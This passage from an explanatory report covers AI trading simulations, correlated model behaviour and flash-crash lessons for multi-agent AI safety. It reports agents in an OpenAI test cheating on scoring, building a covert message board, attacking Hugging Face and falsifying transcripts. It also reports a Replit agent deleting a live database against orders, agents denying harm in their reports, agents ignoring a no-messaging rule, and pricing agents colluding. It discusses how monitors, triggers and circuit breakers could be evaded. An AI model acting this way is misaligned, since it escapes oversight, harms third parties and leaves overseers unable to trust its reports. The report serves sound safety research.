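Kohli simulated a slower kind of AI trading, in which agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents follow programmed rules instead of running on language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models. They trade 20 large American shares once a day, with price changes resampled from 1990 to 2022.

The main measure is how far the agents' own trades push the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Averaged over three runs, this joint selling lowered share prices by 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The effect grew more slowly than the agents' share of the market, increasing by a little under 40% when that share doubled.

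Joint selling was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as under an older type of automated adviser with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month. The estimate is imprecise. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79.

Clients whose agents use the same models get similar opinions, however many clients there are. Kohli expresses this as the number of independent investors who would produce the same combined demand:

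N_eff = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

Here h is the part of an agent's opinion that depends on the individual client, ρ is the part of the remainder that all models share, and H measures how concentrated the market for models is. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so it equals 1 if everyone uses one model. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. With these values, millions of clients act like two independent investors. Even if no company had a noticeable market share, the number would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still agree with one another.

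In this simulation, such similar opinions did not make market-wide selling worse. Suppose 1,000 agents hold shares A and B, and all come to prefer A. If each moves $10 from B to A, the price of B falls and the price of A rises, but the market as a whole hardly changes. If a risk rule instead makes every agent sell $5 of each share, the sales also total $10,000, but no purchases offset them and both prices fall.

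Two such rules caused most of the joint selling. One reduces a client's shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and the other halves them after a 15% loss. Kohli compared several ways to reduce the effect.

| Remedy | Change in joint selling | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models instead of one dominant model | 0% | ±5 points |
| Advice that depends more on the individual client | +6% | ±3 points |
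| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | ±6 points |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on days of heavy activity | −35% | ±4 points |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% | ±6 points |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 points |

The best remedy depended on the rule. Varying the settings worked well for rules based on volatility, while slower trading worked better for rules based on losses. Combining the two had no measurable cost for clients.

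Using more models did help when only one model made a mistake. When the dominant model became too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the model had only a tenth of the users. Using more models did not help when they all made the same mistake.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points but made the slow decline of 2008 about 1.5 points shallower. In 2008, they sold early and bought again before prices reached their lowest point.

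The finding about shared models depends on the simulation's design, in which the AI model picks the shares and a separate rule decides when to reduce risk. Changing the model therefore cannot change when clients leave the market. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, the language model itself decides whether to sell as the price falls, and replacing two-thirds of the DeepSeek agents with agents based on other models reduced the damage. Whether using a variety of models prevents joint selling may therefore depend on how much of the risk decision people leave to the model.

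Kohli's simulation also leaves out traders who would sell ahead of the agents, or buy from them once prices had fallen too far. It runs in daily steps, so it provides no evidence about events that last seconds or minutes.

### Traders that pull prices towards their true value

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that language models can steady a market. In 100 rounds of trading, the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The researchers gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They ran each version five times.

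The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only agents traded, the average gap ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Gemini had the smallest gap because it traded most aggressively against wrong prices. Similar behaviour helped here because all the agents were right.

The researchers then gave every agent the same market commentary, which wrongly claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap grew to five to seven times its size with random traders alone. Adding agents widened the gap further because they all made the same mistake. The researchers ran each version of this test only three times.

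Ross and colleagues also measured how alike the models were. Seven models each responded to 64 market situations, and the researchers removed the part of each response that a wrong price could explain. The remaining behaviour was correlated between models, and the correlation was stronger among more capable ones. If ρ is the average correlation and σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the variance of the average of N models is

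ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

The variance of a single model was 0.021. Averaging more models reduced this to no less than about 0.010. With ten models the variance is about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models had been independent.

Pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies, which suggests that buying models from several companies may give little protection. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they were not independent observations, and the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics imply.

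Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), prices in auctions among language models moved towards the competitive level less reliably than in auctions among people. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), earlier tests suggested that language models would dampen price swings, but may have used too few types of agent. In the paper's own markets, which had six traders and ran for 50 periods, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to increase its profits by anticipating what others would do, which made prices more volatile.

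### Speculators that learn not to compete

Agents can also coordinate without language or a shared source of news. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error. They had private information about an asset's value and could not communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than they would under normal competition. This let them keep more of the profit from their information.

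The cooperation arose in two ways. In some markets, the speculators learned to hold back as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively when it did not. In others, they lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck and gave up on them, a mistake they all made because they used the same learning method.

As a result, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid. This supports Hall's warning about collusion, but the simulation did not test flash crashes. Its speculators also used a simple learning method over very many rounds, so they poorly represent a language model that enters a market with general knowledge.

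### Value, price and the missing fast traders

The language models steadied prices in one simulation and deepened falls in another largely because they had different information. Ross and colleagues gave their agents an estimate of the share's true value. Wang and Saxena gave theirs recent prices and the size of their own loss, but no estimate of value. Without some idea of value, an agent cannot recognise that a falling share has become cheap. Such estimates are most needed in a real crash, but they are also least reliable then, because nobody yet knows whether the fall reflects bad news.

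There is some evidence that language models follow prices when they have little other information. Kohli cites research in which the models' forecasts of share returns relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts did. However, Gemini bought after a price fall, so this is not true of every model in every situation.

None of the simulations of falling markets includes fast traders with limited capital, although real agents would mostly trade with them. In the NASDAQ records from 2008 and 2009, such traders bought when one company's shares suddenly fell, but sold when three or more companies' shares fell together. If they still behave this way, agents that sell one company's shares after misjudging it would find buyers more easily than agents whose risk rules make them sell everything at once.

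## What carries over to AI agents outside markets

Some AI safety researchers treat the flash crash of May 2010 as a warning about AI agents that do other kinds of work, such as writing software or booking hotels. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites the crash as an example of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. The review found no papers from AI companies mainly about such risks, although it notes that Google DeepMind had a team working on multi-agent questions. Two groups of researchers have since developed the comparison further.

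### What researchers infer from the flash crash

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the crash as a feedback loop among automated agents. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act faster than their human overseers, so the researchers expect more instability as fast AI agents spread. They also worry that a few AI models could make decisions for a vast number of seemingly unrelated agents. They suggest that regulators could require AI systems to pause, or return to earlier strategies, when their behaviour crosses a threshold.

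Hammond and colleagues point out that most research on unstable interactions uses small, abstract games, and they knew of no chaotic behaviour of this kind in the leading AI systems of the time.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade services with one another faster than people can supervise. They predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain for their users faster and faster because each user wants a better deal. The harm from a crash among agents would depend on how closely their economy is connected to the human one. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread of losses. But the researchers expect a closely connected economy to develop by default, because no single company or government controls the boundary between the two.

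Account records from the 2010 crash show that the fastest traders were buying in its first minutes, so Tomašev and colleagues are too confident when they say that automated trading algorithms are thought to have triggered it. Hammond and colleagues fit the evidence better in saying that these programs contributed to the crash without causing it. Neither group discusses ordinary trading days, when programs race one another thousands of times and prices stay stable.

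### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Share and futures markets | Populations of AI agents | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Microseconds to milliseconds | Usually seconds or minutes | People can stop a chain reaction if they notice it |
| Shared scarce resource | Waiting orders | Often, such as computing capacity or a shared service | Agents can overload something they all need |
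| Common price signal | Yes | Only where agents buy, sell or bid | Fewer automatic links, but no obvious trigger for a pause |
| Correlated behaviour | Partly, through similar strategies and risk rules | Likely, because many agents use a few models | The same mistake can occur in many places at once |
| Central place to impose a halt | Yes, at each exchange | Only within one company or platform | Nobody can pause all agents on the internet |
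| Complete timestamped records | Yes, at each exchange | Partial, and agents may be able to alter them | Causes are harder to establish |
| Power to cancel what was done | For clearly mistaken trades | Sometimes | Many checks have to come before the action |

The biggest difference between markets and other settings is that agents outside markets have no common price. In a market, one program's sale changes a price that all the others read, so they can react without communicating. If a coding agent deletes a file at one company, agents at other companies have nothing to react to. Outside markets, agents need another link to affect each other, such as a message, a shared document or a service that slows down for everyone. Chain reactions should therefore be less common there, but the links are harder to list in advance.

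Mistakes can still build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. The errors accumulated from one rewrite to the next, with no feedback loop.

They also cite a simulation in which a single malicious image spread through a network of up to a million agents. If every affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, the number doubles each time and exceeds a million after 20 rounds, which takes 100 seconds if each round lasts five seconds. The real spread would be slower towards the end, because affected agents would increasingly meet others that already had the image, but agents that are individually slow can still produce a fast outbreak.

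The evidence for correlated behaviour is stronger. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported AI agent incidents as 108 offline tests and ran five models from four companies through them. All five models caused the reported harm in 18 tests and none did in 51, so they agreed in almost two-thirds of the tests. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. Mixing models from several companies may therefore give little protection, as one of the trading experiments also suggested.

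Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the type of harm it causes. Of the 72 collected incidents that caused real-world harm, 32 mainly involved lost data and ten involved disclosed data. A company can restore deleted files if it has a backup, but it cannot take back confidential information that outsiders have already seen.

### Too many actions to review

A group of agents can do more than people can review even if each agent is slower than a person. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, or 200 actions a second in total. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can check one in 2,000, so reviewing everything would take 2,000 people working at the same time.

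Random checks would miss most problems. The agents take 720,000 actions an hour, and one reviewer can check 360. If 100 of the actions belong to a harmful chain, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. An automatic filter that flags one action in 2,000 would reduce the work to what one person can do, but safety would then depend on the filter flagging the harmful actions.

Requiring approval for each consequential action can prevent harm on a small scale. Wang and colleagues simulated a user who approved only what the task called for, and none of the 135 sessions across five models caused harm. However, one model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) under this rule, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard. The comparison is rough because the approval rule applied to a smaller set of tasks. A real person who has to approve hundreds of requests may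 also stop reading them carefully.

### Few recorded cases of agents setting one another off

Few harmful interactions among AI agents have been publicly reported. Wang and colleagues found 199 suitable agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and only eight of them (4%) came from multi-agent settings. This count may leave out some interactions, because each incident has only one label for where the agent was working.

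Most real-world harm in the collection had a simpler cause. In 62 of the 72 harmful incidents there was no attacker, and the agent typically missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit, with no other agent involved, deleted a customer's live database during a period when the customer had forbidden changes.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events publicly disclosed since 2022. It has a category for faults that spread across agents, sessions or workflows. But it includes only disclosed events and has no count of agents that ran without trouble, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

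### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest case of agents triggering reactions in one another happened inside OpenAI, during a cybersecurity test of tens of thousands of agents. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

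On 8 July, agents that were looking for ways to cheat on a test began leaving messages for one another in a shared software repository. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

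The attack grew much like a feedback loop. After one agent found a weakness and another confirmed it, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in, hundreds of them dropping other projects to do so. Their results gave later arrivals more to work with. Correlated behaviour also played a part, since the agents ran on only two models and many had the same kind of impossible task. But the investigators concluded that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

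Wang and colleagues tested the first step of this process with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help, the first after about a minute. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. This is good evidence that listing the board affected whether agents posted. However, no agent with a key opened the board, so the experiment reproduced the requests but not the cooperation that followed.

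In another version, the researchers told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key did so. These agents also saw an extra sentence about scoring, which may have made them try harder to finish. The rule clearly failed to prevent messaging, but the extra sentence makes it unclear how much effect the rule had.

The events at OpenAI took days, so speed alone cannot explain why nobody stopped them. The agents sent about nine messages and files a minute on average. Two reviewers on duty at all times could have spent ten seconds on each, though they would have fallen behind at the busiest times. OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then, activity had dropped, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

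This is one incident in an OpenAI test environment where the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards. It shows that AI agents can draw one another into harmful behaviour without an attacker, but it is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do so.

### Outages, pricing programs and repair agents

A series of technology failures in November 2026 led to speculation that AI systems were bringing one another down. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the outages were probably unconnected. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that sources at banks and the National Security Agency told Congress that urgent software updates, made to fix weaknesses AI had found, had overloaded their systems. If this account is right, the outages came from correlated behaviour, with many organisations reacting to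 the same news, rather than from a chain reaction among AI agents.

Evidence on AI pricing programs comes mainly from experiments. Wang and Saxena cite research in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Customers would pay more, but this is a different problem from a sudden collapse in prices.

Agents that repair computer systems may be a closer match to trading programs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer compares them to automatic control systems, because they act to keep other systems healthy. Two such agents could enter a feedback loop if each treated the other's repair as a new fault. Suppose one agent adds servers because a website is slow, and another removes them because spending has risen. The website slows again, and the cycle repeats.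 Hochstein is making a forecast and does not describe a recorded case of this kind.

### How a circuit breaker for agents would work

The most detailed proposal comes from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They imagine a purpose-built market in which AI agents trade services, with controlled connections to the outside world. Its circuit breakers would work in stages:

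1. Software watches for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly.
2. If the problem is local, the system charges more for transactions or limits how often certain fast agents can send requests.
3. If the problem is more serious, the system pauses all non-essential agent activity.
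4. The pause automatically sends the problem for analysis.
5. Full activity resumes after the analysis has identified the type of problem and, if necessary, contained it.

An advantage of this design is that a false alarm need not stop everything. The paper also notes that stopping one agent is not enough if it has already passed work to others, so the system would have to track every delegated task. The paper does not test the design and says that many of the design's parts still need development.

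The main difficulty with using circuit breakers outside markets is that someone has to control the agents' interactions. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, expects agents to interact mostly in an economy that nobody designed, where no one would have that control. The circuit breakers it proposes are therefore most practical inside one company or on one platform.

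### Restarting after a pause

The E-mini's five-second pause could end with an auction, but most other work has no equivalent. An agent paused halfway through moving a database may resume with a plan that no longer fits, because people or other agents may have changed the files in the meantime. The operator would have to check what each agent had finished and what had changed since. A cautious operator could restart 1,000 agents in groups of 100, so that a recurring problem would at first involve only a tenth of them.

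OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack shows how a restart can fail. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using the software repository as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed several weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages there. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while an earlier message board existed, which may have made the new one easier to find.

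The pause dealt with a compromised server, but the people leading the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. By the standard Tomašev and colleagues propose, OpenAI restarted too soon because it had not fully identified the problem. A longer pause would have helped only if the company had used the time to find out what the agents were doing.

### Limits on each agent and on the whole group

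Limits on single agents, like checks inside single trading firms, don't cap the combined activity of the group. Suppose 1,000 agents may each send 20 requests a minute to a service that can handle 250 requests a second. Together they can send 333 a second and overload the service, even though no agent exceeds its limit. A spending limit of $50 a day per agent would still let the group spend $50,000 a day.

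The owner of the shared service is often best placed to set a combined limit, because the owner can see the total demand even if the agents belong to many companies. But if agents know that the service will soon reach its limit and turn requests away, they have a reason to send theirs early, much as investors may sell before a market closes.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small charge for each interaction between agents, to discourage spam and reduce the risk of flash crashes. They warn that this could have drawbacks. At a tenth of a cent per message, the 70,000 messages and files in the OpenAI case would have cost only $70, while the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would pay $17,280 a day for routine work if each action incurred the charge. A flat charge therefore falls mainly on steady, high-volume activity and may barely affect a short burst of harmful messages.

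Other controls would have to come from model developers or governments. A developer could slow or stop every agent that uses a model on its servers, whichever company deployed the agent, but not agents that run on a downloaded copy. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might control the timing of model updates for the most important systems, so that they do not all happen together. Staggered updates would give people time to notice a fault before it reached every agent.

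Central control has its own risks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take over the system that enforces the rules and disable its safeguards. Even without a takeover, a fault in that system could stop many useful agents at once.

### Choosing a trigger without a price

A 5% price fall is easy to measure and clearly matters to traders. A sudden rise in messages between agents is harder to interpret, because it could mean trouble or just more work than usual. In the OpenAI case, it would have been easy to tell which, because the company meant the agents to be isolated and even one message between them was a sign that something had gone wrong.

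Teams of agents need an alarm threshold based on their normal activity. Suppose an operator pauses a team whenever it sends more messages in a minute than it does in 99.9% of ordinary minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the team would stop about ten times a week even if nothing were wrong. This would be tolerable if the first response were only a brief slowdown, but too disruptive if every alarm stopped all work.

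Message counts also measure harm only indirectly. A better trigger for a full pause might be an unusual number of actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and the release of private data. An operator could count these without knowing why the agents were taking them. The operator would need to test the threshold on ordinary days, because a company may have good reasons to delete thousands of old files at once.

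Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, because capable agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. The drawback, as with the secret triggers on some European exchanges, is that businesses that depend on the agents cannot plan for a pause without knowing what might cause it.

### Records that agents cannot alter

After a failure, investigators need to know what each agent did and what it had read beforehand. The agents' own accounts are unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. In the OpenAI case, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of many messages.

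A separate system should therefore keep the records, out of the agents' reach. Tomašev and colleagues propose a shared log whose entries cannot be changed once added, and a permanent identity for each agent, linked to its legal owner. Together, these would give investigators something like the account records that regulators can obtain from an exchange.

Companies would also need to record incidents in a common format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) found that no standard existed for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built has 487 records, but public sources gave no information about the safeguards involved in 390 of them. The sources also gave too little information to analyze whether the damage was reversible.

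One model for sharing such information is NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which combines several reports of the same event into one record. Kumar and colleagues note that even that system cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen, because people choose what to report. To estimate the risk from interacting agents, companies would also have to record the days when their agents worked together and nothing went wrong.
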